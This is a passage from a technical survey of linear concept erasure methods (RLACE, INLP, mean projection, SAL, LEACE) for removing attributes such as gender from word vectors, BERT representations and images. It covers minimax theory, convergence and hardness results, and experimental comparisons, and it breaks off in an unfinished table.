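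Alternating gradient steps do not always settle, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that the loss did not converge smoothly. (They originally described the relaxed game as convex–concave, a claim they have since withdrawn.) In the word-vector experiments, they therefore froze the eraser after every 1,000 batches, trained the classifier to convergence and recorded its loss, then kept the eraser that produced the highest loss. Judging each eraser against a fully trained classifier guards against the overconfidence that half-trained classifiers cause in deep adversarial training.

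### Word vectors

The first experiments use GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how far each word lies along the direction from "she" to "he" and labelled the 7,500 words at each end as female-biased or male-biased. Because these labels came from a linear rule, a linear classifier could recover them perfectly, and the test favours linear methods.

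After RLACE deleted a single dimension, a new linear classifier's accuracy fell almost to 50%. It stayed there for every K tested, up to 20. Accuracy had still not fallen to 50% after INLP deleted 20 dimensions. An older method by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues finds gender directions from the differences between ten pairs of words such as "woman" and "man". Deleting up to ten of those directions hardly affected the classifier's accuracy.

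The INLP paper took the success of many perpendicular classifiers as evidence that gender occupies many dimensions. The RLACE result contradicts this for linear information. As the four-cluster example shows, INLP's later classifiers can pick up remnants of a signal that deleting one well-chosen direction would have removed.

Two nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy after the deletion. One was a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, and the other was a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The paper therefore recommends passing the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

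Removing one dimension also weakened stereotyped associations. The Word Embedding Association Test measures, for instance, whether mathematical words are closer to male names than artistic words are. Its effect size d is zero when there is no difference. The table gives d for the original vectors and after each method, with RLACE and INLP deleting one dimension each:

| Comparison | Original | Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | INLP | RLACE |
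|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

RLACE roughly halves the associations and raises their p-values to between 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold. But effect sizes near 0.8 are large by convention, so the stereotypes remain.

The vectors seem to keep their meaning. The correlation between their similarities and human judgements of word similarity was 0.399 before the deletion and 0.392 after it. Among 15 randomly chosen words, 12 kept the same three nearest neighbours. "Meals" replaced "cooking" among the neighbours of "dishes", and "brothers" and "daughters" swapped places among those of "sisters".

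### Biographies

The harder test uses the biographies dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues took BERT's last-layer vector for a marker placed before each text and reduced it to 300 dimensions. They trained the eraser on 100,000 biographies, then retrained a linear classifier to predict profession from the edited vectors.

With BERT frozen, deleting one dimension lowered a linear attacker's accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP needed about 100 dimensions to hide gender as well:

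| BERT model | Eraser | Dimensions deleted | Attacker on gender | Profession accuracy | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 |
| Frozen | RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 |
| Frozen | RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| Frozen | INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
| Frozen | INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 0 | 96.9% | 85.1% | 12.3 |
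| Fine-tuned | RLACE | 1 | 54.6% | 85.1% | 11.7 |
| Fine-tuned | INLP | 100 | 53.0% | 85.0% | 11.3 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so after RLACE removes one dimension, a linear attacker does little better than that. Removing the first INLP direction barely affects the attacker, even though the classifier it came from was nearly perfect.

When INLP and RLACE each delete 100 dimensions from the frozen model, INLP lowers profession accuracy by seven points and RLACE lowers it by two. This is probably because INLP keeps removing directions that predict gender, and many of those also help predict profession. After the first dimension, RLACE can't improve its objective further, so its remaining choices are closer to arbitrary. On the fine-tuned model, whose vectors are already adapted to the profession task, neither method lowers accuracy much.

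The TPR gap shrank far less than the attacker's accuracy did. On the fine-tuned model, a linear attacker could barely predict gender after the removal, but the gap fell by less than one point. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between the two measures is unclear.

### An adversarially trained BERT

In the same experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues compared RLACE directly with removal during training. They fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while a gradient reversal layer trained it to hide gender. They tried both a linear gender classifier and one with a hidden layer of 300 units. The accuracy of these classifiers was always below 55% by the end of training, which many researchers would have taken as evidence that the removal had worked.

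New attackers then predicted gender with 99.2% accuracy when the model had been trained against the linear classifier and 99.6% when it had been trained against the larger one, compared with 96.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The TPR gap did not shrink either, at 12.4 and 12.8 points compared with 12.3. Adversarial training failed much more completely here than in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with tweets, where it removed at least part of the leakage.

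The paper doesn't describe a search over λ, so a better-tuned version might have hidden more. Still, a projection that deletes one direction after training succeeded where updating all of BERT did not. In their conference talk, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that constraining a model is sometimes valuable, despite the trend towards more parameters.

### Photographs

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied RLACE to the raw pixels of celebrity photographs, because people can see the effect of deleting a direction from an image but not from a word vector. They shrank each image to 50 by 50 grey pixels and treated it as a vector of 2,500 numbers. For each of six attributes (glasses, smiles, moustaches, beards, baldness and hats), deleting one dimension brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of always guessing the more common answer.

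A direction in pixel space is an image, and deleting it means subtracting some multiple of that image from every photograph. When the attribute was glasses, the edited faces all seemed to be wearing dark glasses. For smiles, the area around the mouth became blurred. Giving everyone glasses prevents a classifier from telling who originally wore them, so an attribute can be hidden without making it disappear. The researchers note that the method may not always find a solution of this kind.

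### A later comparison with INLP

RLACE's advantage over INLP does not carry over to every dataset and measure. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested both on frozen vectors reduced to 128 dimensions. They required a linear attacker's score on the attribute, adjusted for guessing, to stay below 10%. They then measured task accuracy in whichever group of examples had the lowest accuracy:

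| Data | No erasure | INLP | RLACE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 56.5% | 27.9% | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Biographies | 78.8% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Tweets | 39.2% | 52.1% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Online comments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 53.3% | 52.6% |

INLP matches or beats RLACE on all four datasets. RLACE is within one point of *LEACE*, a later method that finds its eraser in a single computation.

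The largest losses are on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the unwanted attribute is the background. Water birds mostly appear over water, so a direction that separates the backgrounds also helps to separate the birds. Pont and Garth propose a preprocessing step that disentangles the two, and with it RLACE reached 74.7% in the worst group. This suggests that the losses come mainly from the overlap between task and attribute, which a game that ignores Y does not account for.

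## When these games can be solved

Solving a game between an eraser and an attribute classifier requires that the game have a stable solution and that the training procedure reach it. A classical theorem gives conditions under which a stable solution exists, but it doesn't cover whether training will reach it.

### The minimax theorem

Let f(x, y) be any game in which one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. Moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player can respond to the first player's choice. Therefore

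$$\max_y \min_x f(x,y) \;\le\; \min_x \max_y f(x,y)$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the minimax and maximin values are equal in games where each player randomises over a finite number of moves, and Maurice Sion extended the result in 1958. The version useful for the games in this field assumes that each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, and that the payoff f is continuous, convex in x and concave in y. The order of play then makes no difference, and the game has a saddle point, a pair (x\*, y\*) from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

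Without the curvature condition, a game may have no saddle point. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example f(x, y) = (x − y)², where one player chooses x to minimize f and the other chooses y to maximize it, both between 0 and 1. If x is chosen first, the best choice is ½, and the other player then gets ¼ by choosing either 0 or 1. If y is chosen first, the minimizing player sets x equal to y and f is 0. Because these two values differ, there is no saddle point. The function is convex in x, as the theorem requires, but it is also convex in y, where the theorem requires concavity.

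### A solution that gradient steps miss

The function f(x, y) = xy meets the curvature condition because it is linear in each variable. Its saddle point is (0, 0). If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, so the squared distance from the solution becomes

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

With η = 0.1, every step multiplies the players' distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started, unless they reach the edge of their sets first. A smaller step size slows this divergence but doesn't prevent it.

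Having the players take turns helps somewhat. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that alternating updates on this game stay bounded but never converge. Gradient reversal updates the encoder and the attribute classifier simultaneously, whereas Edwards and Storkey's method and RLACE alternate.

One remedy is to average the positions visited. With alternating steps, the average's distance from (0, 0) shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but with simultaneous steps even the average moves away. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a similar rate for a wider class of games with this product form, provided that the equilibrium lies strictly inside the sets the players choose from.

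Another remedy is the extragradient method. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to move from the original position. On xy, this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901, so after 1,000 steps less than 1% of the original distance remains. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) combines the method with averaging when the gradients are noisy.

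### Why neural encoders fall outside the theorem

The joint objective for training an encoder is L_Y − λL_Z, which the encoder and task classifier minimize and the attribute classifier maximizes. The theorem would need L_Z to be convex in the attribute classifier's weights, which is true for logistic regression but not for a classifier with a hidden layer.

The two-unit network that recovers gender from the four clusters shows why the loss is not convex in the network's weights. Its first hidden unit responds to x₁ + x₂ and its second to −x₁ − x₂. Swapping the units gives another network with the same predictions and the same near-zero loss. Halfway between the two sets of weights, both units have input weights of zero, so the network gives everyone the same output and its loss is at least 0.693. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

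The convexity condition on the encoder's side fails even without hidden layers. A logistic attribute classifier's loss, L_Z, is convex in the weights of a linear encoder, so the term the encoder minimizes, −λL_Z, is concave. The convexity of L_Z also violates the concavity assumption in Zhang and colleagues' convergence proposition.

The general guarantees for averaging and extragradient are for convex–concave games, so they do not carry over either. Averaging two networks' weights can also destroy what both have learned, as the midpoint above shows.

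### What was wrong with RLACE's convexity claim

Ravfogel and colleagues originally argued that the set of projections was the only source of non-convexity in their game, and that replacing it with the Fantope made the game convex–concave. They withdrew this claim in footnote 4 of the paper's seventh version and credited the correction to David Schneider-Joseph, who co-wrote *LEACE*.

For fixed weights θ, the score θᵀPx is linear in P and the loss is a convex function of the score, so the loss is convex in P. The eraser maximizes the loss over P, so the minimax theorem would require the loss to be concave in P. Optimizing over the Fantope makes the eraser's feasible set convex but does not change the curvature of the loss.

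A player who maximizes a convex function by following its gradient can get stuck at a local maximum. Suppose one player chooses y between 0 and 1 to maximize (x − y)², while x stays at 0.4. The best choice is y = 1, which gives 0.36, but a player who starts at y = 0.3 and follows the gradient ends at y = 0, which gives only 0.16.

Older copies with the original claim are still online, so it is worth checking the version before citing the paper. The experimental figures also differ between versions. RLACE reduces the TPR gap for frozen BERT from 2.9 points to 2.0 in one version that uses the max–min form, and from 14.5 to 10.9 in another.

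### What the order of play decides

Suppose the attribute classifier moves first, choosing weights θ. The eraser can then delete the direction θ, which makes every score zero. The classifier therefore can't do better than a predictor that ignores X, and it can guarantee that predictor's loss by choosing θ = 0. The value of the min–max game is therefore the no-information loss, whether X predicts gender perfectly or not at all.

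For a binary attribute, the max–min game has the same value, because deleting the direction of the difference between the two groups' means achieves linear guardedness. But an eraser that moves first must delete that direction to get this value, or some linear classifier would beat the constant prediction.

The resulting projection, P\*, and zero classifier weights form a saddle point (P\*, 0), even though the minimax theorem doesn't guarantee that this game has one. It is a saddle point because nonzero weights don't lower the classifier's loss under P\*, and when the weights are zero, the loss is the same for every projection.

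### When the relaxation is harmless

The Fantope lets the eraser shrink directions instead of deleting them. In the max–min order with unrestricted weights, this does not give the eraser an unfair advantage during training.

The classifier's score is (Pθ)ᵀx, so the weights it can effectively apply to x are the vectors in the range of P. Shrinking a direction by any factor above zero leaves it in the range, so only complete deletion removes it. A blend M, with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and trace K, can completely delete at most K directions. For every blend there is therefore an ordinary projection that deletes the same directions, plus others if the blend deleted fewer than K. The classifier can do no better against that projection than against the blend, so the best projection does as well as the best blend.

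This argument fails if the classifier's weights have a size limit. Suppose the attribute consists of two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that X has two coordinates that simply copy them. The classifier predicts both numbers by linear regression, and the eraser may delete one direction. Limit the squares of the classifier's four weights to a total of 0.25. The table gives its lowest squared error, where 2 means no information:

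| Eraser's choice | Weights limited | Weights unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one direction | 1.25 | 1 |
| Halve both coordinates | 1.36 | 0 |

When the classifier's weights are limited in size, the eraser does best by halving both coordinates, which blends deleting one with deleting the other. A classifier later trained without that limit recovers both numbers exactly. Weight decay and early stopping keep weights small in practice, so a blend that looks good during training may leave the information recoverable. The binary case is safer because one complete deletion already raises the classifier's loss to the no-information level, which no blend can exceed.

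### What gradient steps can promise

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their alternating gradient steps have no convergence guarantee. A small calculation suggests why the method often works anyway.

Take two-dimensional vectors, squared error and an eraser that deletes one direction. Let the deleted direction be off by a small angle δ from the correct one, and let θ be the classifier's weight on the remaining coordinate. The average loss is then approximately

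$$\operatorname{Var}(z) - 2c\,\delta\theta + s\,\theta^2$$

where c measures how strongly X covaries with the attribute and s is the variance of the remaining coordinate. The product δθ makes the players circle, just as xy does. The last term keeps pulling θ back towards zero, which damps the circling, so small steps settle if they start close enough. This covers only the neighbourhood of the solution and doesn't help an eraser that starts far away.

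A more general result covers games in which only one player's problem is well behaved. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) studies a minimizing player with an arbitrary smooth objective against a maximizing player whose objective is concave. If the minimizing player takes much smaller gradient steps than the maximizing player, the method finds a stationary point of the objective that the minimizing player faces when the maximizing player always replies optimally.

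RLACE's max–min game has this form after a change of sign, since the classifier's problem is convex for every fixed P. But the theorem requires the second player's set to be bounded, and bounding the classifier's weights breaks the argument that the relaxation is harmless. It is therefore hard to have both guarantees for attributes with several numbers. A stationary point may also be far from the best one, and can be slow to reach. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) gives an upper bound proportional to ε⁻⁶ on the number of gradient evaluations needed for accuracy ε, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. Weight decay would make the second player's objective strongly concave, which reduces this factor to 4.

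The missing guarantee matters less in practice because checking an eraser is much easier than finding one. With P fixed, training a logistic regression is a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. If the lowest loss equals the no-information loss, P is a global optimum for the data in hand, however it was found. This check doesn't work for a deep eraser against a deep attribute classifier.

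### What the hardness results prove

Ravfogel and colleagues' corrected paper cites Daskalakis and colleagues for the claim that general games of this kind are NP-hard. Daskalakis and colleagues prove a more specific result: it is NP-hard to decide whether even an approximate min–max point exists when f is smooth but not convex.

A weaker goal is to find an approximate local min–max point, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is below √(2ε/L), where L limits how fast the gradient can change, but finding one is PPAD-complete. With L = 1 and ε = 0.005, for example, the guarantee holds for δ below 0.1.

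Every problem in PPAD has a solution. In the standard example, each point in a huge directed graph has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and the task is to find another endpoint given the start of one path. Another endpoint must exist, but following the arrows may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

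Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. Any algorithm that can only evaluate f and its gradient at chosen points needs a number of evaluations exponential in at least one of four quantities: the dimension, 1/ε, and the two constants that limit the function's slope and curvature. Finding an approximate local minimum of an ordinary function takes a number of evaluations proportional to L/ε. They attribute the difference to the fact that minimization lowers the function's value at every step, so it can never return to an earlier point, whereas two opposed players can cycle.

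The hardness proofs for local points rely on joint constraints, under which one player's move limits what the other may do. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that with such constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even when f is bilinear, like xy. These results did not cover concept erasure, where the encoder's weights do not limit the attribute classifier's, or vice versa.

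Several papers closed the gap in 2026. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard when each player chooses numbers between 0 and 1. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exponential bound on evaluations also holds in this setting. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

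All of these constructions need many variables. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, find a milder form of hardness even when each player controls a single number. A deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, so this lower bound grows tenfold when the answer must be 100 times as accurate.

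These are worst-case results about functions designed to be difficult. They rule out a fast general-purpose algorithm, but they do not show that removing gender from a set of biographies is hard. They also do not apply to RLACE's max–min game, because local solutions are tractable when one player's problem is concave and the constraints are independent. This guarantee does not cover games in which the attribute classifier has hidden layers.

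### An exact solution for linear players

Some erasure games can be solved to a global optimum even though they are not convex–concave. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) solves one in which the encoder, the task classifier and the attribute classifier are all linear and both classifiers minimize squared error. This game includes the task label, which RLACE ignores.

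For any fixed encoder, linear regression gives both classifiers' best responses exactly. Substituting these into the objective leaves an optimization problem over the encoder alone, which is neither convex nor differentiable. Shrinking a direction in the representation to a thousandth of its size does not change the objective, because the regressions can rescale it, but shrinking it to zero removes its information, so the objective jumps.

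The way round this is to search over which directions to keep, since their scale doesn't matter. First transform X so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let C_XZ and C_XY be the cross-covariance matrices of X with the target attribute and the task label, and compute

$$B=\lambda\,C_{XZ}C_{XZ}^{\top}-(1-\lambda)\,C_{XY}C_{XY}^{\top}$$

Here λ runs from 0, where only the task counts, to 1, where only removal counts. For a unit vector u, uᵀBu is λ times the variance of Z that u explains, minus (1 − λ) times the variance of Y that it explains. A negative value means the direction is worth keeping. The optimal encoder keeps the eigenvectors of B with negative eigenvalues, up to any limit the user sets on their number.

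For example, suppose X has two coordinates after the transformation, and that gender and profession are numbers with variance 1. Gender has covariances (0.8, 0) with the two coordinates, and profession has (0.6, 0.6). Linear regression on X then explains 64% of the variance in gender and 72% of the variance in profession. With λ = ½,

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.14&-0.18\\-0.18&-0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.22 and −0.26, so the encoder keeps one direction, approximately (0.41, 0.91). This direction explains 11% of the variance in gender and 63% of the variance in profession. As λ approaches 1, the kept direction approaches (0, 1), which explains none of the variance in gender and 36% in profession. The 36% is the most that any linear encoder can preserve while hiding gender completely from linear regression. Sadeghi and colleagues give formulas for such limits, so a user can calculate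 before training how much useful information will be lost.

The kernel version first passes the inputs through a fixed nonlinear transformation, then solves the same kind of eigenvalue problem. This makes the encoder nonlinear, but both classifiers remain linear, so the solution is optimal only against linear regression. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, rather than the cube of the number of coordinates as in the linear version.

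### Results of the exact method

The clearest success is on the face photographs with five lighting directions, where guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| Method | Attacker on lighting | Accuracy on identity |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 96% | 78% |
| Xie and colleagues | 57% | 89% |
| Roy and Boddeti | 40% | 89% |
| Exact solution, linear encoder | 21% | 81% |
| Exact solution, kernel encoder | 20% | 86% |

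The kernel encoder loses three points of accuracy on identity and lowers the attacker's accuracy to chance. In a separate test on artificial data, gradient training of the linear game matched the exact trade-off only when λ was small. On CIFAR-100, gradient training was highly unstable and often got stuck, so poor results from linear adversarial training can come from the optimizer as well as from the limits of linear encoders.

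The Adult results are weaker evidence, although they look equally good. An attacker with a hidden layer predicted gender with 67.4% accuracy, no better than always answering "man", and income accuracy was 84.1%, close to the 85.0% from the original data. But always answering "man" would be the best strategy even for an attacker who knew everyone's true income. About 30% of men and 11% of women in this dataset are high earners, so men make up roughly 85% of high earners and 61% of the rest. An attacker could therefore learn something about gender from income without predicting it more accurately. A test on balanced data would be more informative.

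Sadeghi and colleagues' comparison also includes Roy and Boddeti's entropy method, whose reported results are disputed. On the German credit data, they list it at 80.0% attacker accuracy and 72.5% task accuracy, close to what Klein and Nabi report, but they keep the original 40% on lighting. Boddeti worked on both the comparison and the original paper, so the large gain first reported on the credit data is probably a mistake, while the gain on lighting may be real.

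### Exact classifiers around a deep encoder

The exact method needs good features as input and takes a lot of computation on large datasets. In 2021, Sadeghi and colleagues kept the exact classifiers but replaced the encoder with a deep network. Both classifiers are kernel ridge regressions, which fit curved functions by solving a system of linear equations, with a penalty on large weights.

For each batch of examples, the software uses formulas to compute the best version of both classifiers, then differentiates through those formulas to update the encoder. The attribute classifier is therefore always optimal for the current batch, and training becomes ordinary minimization, which avoids the cycling that adversarial training can cause. The encoder is still a deep network, so it may reach only a local optimum.

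They compared this with ordinary gradient training and with extragradient training. On the credit data, where age is the attribute and guessing is right about 81% of the time, the medians and standard deviations over five runs were:

| Training | Task accuracy | New attacker on age |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 76.5% ± 1.1 | 87.1% ± 5.7 |
| Extragradient | 75.6% ± 1.7 | 86.8% ± 4.1 |
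| Exact classifiers | 76.7% ± 2.2 | 80.1% ± 1.5 |

An attacker on the original data scored 87.0%, about the same as the median after either form of gradient training, so neither typically hid anything. Extragradient, which solves the xy game, was hardly any better here. These figures are rough because the dataset has only 1,000 people.

On the CelebA photographs, the researchers tried to predict high cheekbones while hiding whether the person was smiling, two goals that conflict. Ordinary gradient training covered only a small part of the possible trade-off, and results from both gradient methods varied widely between runs. The exact classifiers gave a better and more stable trade-off and took less time to train. Smiling and gender are almost uncorrelated in these photographs, and all three methods could hide gender without hurting smile detection.

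## Removing linear information in one computation

An eraser that only has to defeat linear attackers doesn't need a minimax game. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class means, so the eraser can be built without training a classifier, using only averages and covariances computed in one pass over the data.

### The equal-means theorem

Suppose the class means are equal. Take any linear predictor b + WX and any loss L that is convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. Within each class z, this gives

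$$\mathbb{E}[L(b+WX,z)\mid Z=z]\;\ge\;L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z],z)\;=\;L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X],z)$$

The equality on the right holds because the class mean equals the overall mean. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + W E[X] for every input. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well, and no linear predictor can get below the trivially attainable loss.

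The converse needs only one loss, because linear guardedness has to hold under all of them. Take cross-entropy and two classes, with Z = 1 for women and p for the share of women. The best constant predictor gives everyone a probability p of being a woman. If no linear predictor does better, no small change in the weights can lower the loss from there, so the derivative with respect to the weights is zero:

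$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)X]\;=\;p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]\big)\;=\;0$$

The women's mean and the men's mean therefore both equal the overall mean. With more classes, the same step works for each class. So if the means differ at all, some linear classifier beats guessing, though perhaps only slightly.

Covariances give another way to state the condition. Write Z as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the right class and 0 everywhere else. Then

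$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)=P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid Z=j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

Every class has a positive probability, so the means are equal exactly when all these covariances are zero. The covariances form the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which has one row for each coordinate of X and one column for each class.

### Which linear maps erase an attribute

If an eraser replaces x with Px + b, the new cross-covariance matrix is PΣ_XZ, because adding a constant doesn't change covariances. The eraser therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when P maps every column of Σ_XZ to zero. With k classes, Σ_XZ has k columns, which add up to the zero vector because the coordinates of a one-hot vector add up to 1. At most k − 1 of the columns are linearly independent, so the eraser never has to delete more than k − 1 dimensions. For example, hiding which of 28 professions a biography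 describes requires deleting at most 27 dimensions.

For a binary attribute, the only direction that needs to be deleted is the difference between the class means. Deleting this direction also solves RLACE's game, so subtracting one mean from the other gives a solution faster than RLACE's alternating gradient steps. Ravfogel and colleagues had been surprised that one direction was enough to hide gender, and their corrected paper credits Belrose and colleagues with the later proof.

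Consider vectors with two uncorrelated coordinates, whose variances over the whole population are 4 and 1. Women and men are equally common, and their means are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear classifier is right 75% of the time. It weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to 4, because the second is less noisy.

INLP would start by deleting this classifier's direction, (1, 4). The group means would still differ, and a new linear classifier would be right 57.5% of the time. A second round would delete the only dimension left. The difference between the means points along (1, 1), and deleting that direction instead makes both means zero.

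### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

Pantea Haghighatkhah and four co-authors introduced mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* before Belrose and colleagues proved that it works. In the paper's comparison with INLP on word vectors, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43.

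After 35 rounds of INLP, similarities between the vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, but the improvement evidently came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. The correlation with human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489 with INLP, and only to 0.385 with mean projection. But when the researchers deleted 34 random directions after mean projection, it rose to 0.478 on average.

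They worried more about outliers, since a few extreme points can shift a mean a long way. A linear rule can be accurate even when the means are equal, as in the four-cluster example, and with outliers it can be almost perfect. Suppose that after the projection, all men are at 0 on some coordinate, while 99% of women are at 1 and 1% are at −99. Both means are zero, but if there are as many men as women, the rule "predict woman above 0.5" is still right for 99.5% of people.

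To control accuracy directly, the same researchers propose using Tukey medians, which are central points with many data points on every side. Deleting the direction between the two groups' Tukey medians guarantees that any linear classifier will make at least n/(d + 1) errors, where n is the number of points in each group and d is the number of dimensions. For 7,500 words of each gender in 300 dimensions, that is only 25 errors among 15,000 words. Tukey medians also take a long time to compute in high dimensions, so the researchers recommend using the mean in practice.

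*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) handles attributes with several classes. Its method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), computes the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the representation covaries with Z along them, and SAL deletes the first few. For a binary attribute, SAL is the same as mean projection. The directions also solve RLACE's partial least squares game, so SAL computes that solution directly. Shao and colleagues decide how many directions to delete by comparing the singular values, whereas the theorem gives a definite number, the rank of the matrix.

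In their experiments on word vectors, deleting one direction had no effect on a linear classifier for gender, and deleting two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%, although a binary label should require deleting only one. The method assumes that the vectors have mean zero, and these probably did not. In that case, with one-hot labels, the two columns of the uncentred matrix E[XZᵀ] point toward the two class means instead of along their difference, so they span two dimensions.

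### LEACE and the smallest edit

The theorem determines which directions an eraser must delete but not where the points should end up. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to change the representation as little as possible. It minimizes the mean squared distance between old and new vectors among all maps Px + b that achieve linear guardedness:

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

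Here Σ is the covariance matrix of X, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of Σ^(−1/2)Σ_XZ span. If X doesn't vary in some direction, Σ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place. In the two-dimensional example, the computation goes like this:

1. Whiten the vectors, which means rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. Here this halves the first coordinate, and the women's mean moves to (0.25, 0.5).
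2. Delete the direction between the whitened means, (1, 2), with an orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the whitening by doubling the first coordinate.

The three steps combine into one matrix:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\-0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

We can check it without whitening. Up to scale, x₁ − x₂ is the only linear combination of the coordinates that is uncorrelated with gender, so the new vector can depend only on x₁ − x₂. The best least-squares prediction of x₁ from x₁ − x₂ is 0.8(x₁ − x₂), because their covariance is 4 and the variance of x₁ − x₂ is 5. The best prediction of x₂ is −0.2(x₁ − x₂). These predictions give the two rows of P. LEACE solves a separate least-squares problem for each coordinate, so the same solution is optimal under Euclidean distance and any other distance that comes from an inner product.

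| Method | Direction in which points move | Line on which they end up | Mean squared change | Linear attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1, 4) | through (4, −1) | 1.18 | 57.5% |
| Mean projection | (1, 1) | through (1, −1) | 2.5 | 50% |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | through (4, −1) | 1.6 | 50% |

LEACE moves points in the same direction as mean projection but onto the same line as INLP. Mean projection takes each point to the nearest place on its line, but that line runs diagonally, while most of the variance lies along the first coordinate. The INLP line, which passes through (4, −1), is closer to the data. LEACE reaches it with an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant to the line rather than perpendicular to it.

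In whitened coordinates, the best classifier's direction matches the difference in means, so INLP would need only one round. The number of rounds therefore depends partly on how the coordinates are scaled, which makes it a poor measure of how many dimensions an attribute occupies. The title of *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) makes the same point.

An even smaller edit is possible when the label of every vector is known. The eraser can then subtract (0.5, 0.5) from each woman's vector and add it to each man's, for a mean squared change of 0.5. Belrose and colleagues call this oracle LEACE. It can't be used when the labels are unknown at the time of editing, as they usually are in a deployed system.

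### Results on gender and race

Belrose and colleagues ran a test on the biographies with BERT frozen, plotting a linear attacker's accuracy on gender against the size of the edit. Only LEACE reduced the attacker to chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also roughly 100 times as fast as RLACE.

When a profession classifier trained on the original vectors was applied to the edited ones, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% and its TPR gap fell from 19.8 points to 8.4. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 15.8 points, which undid most of the gain in fairness.

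Shao and colleagues compared SAL, deleting two directions, with INLP. In the tweets below, race and sentiment are correlated 80/20 in training:

| Data | Time to fit, SAL / INLP | Task accuracy, original / SAL / INLP | TPR gap, original / SAL / INLP |
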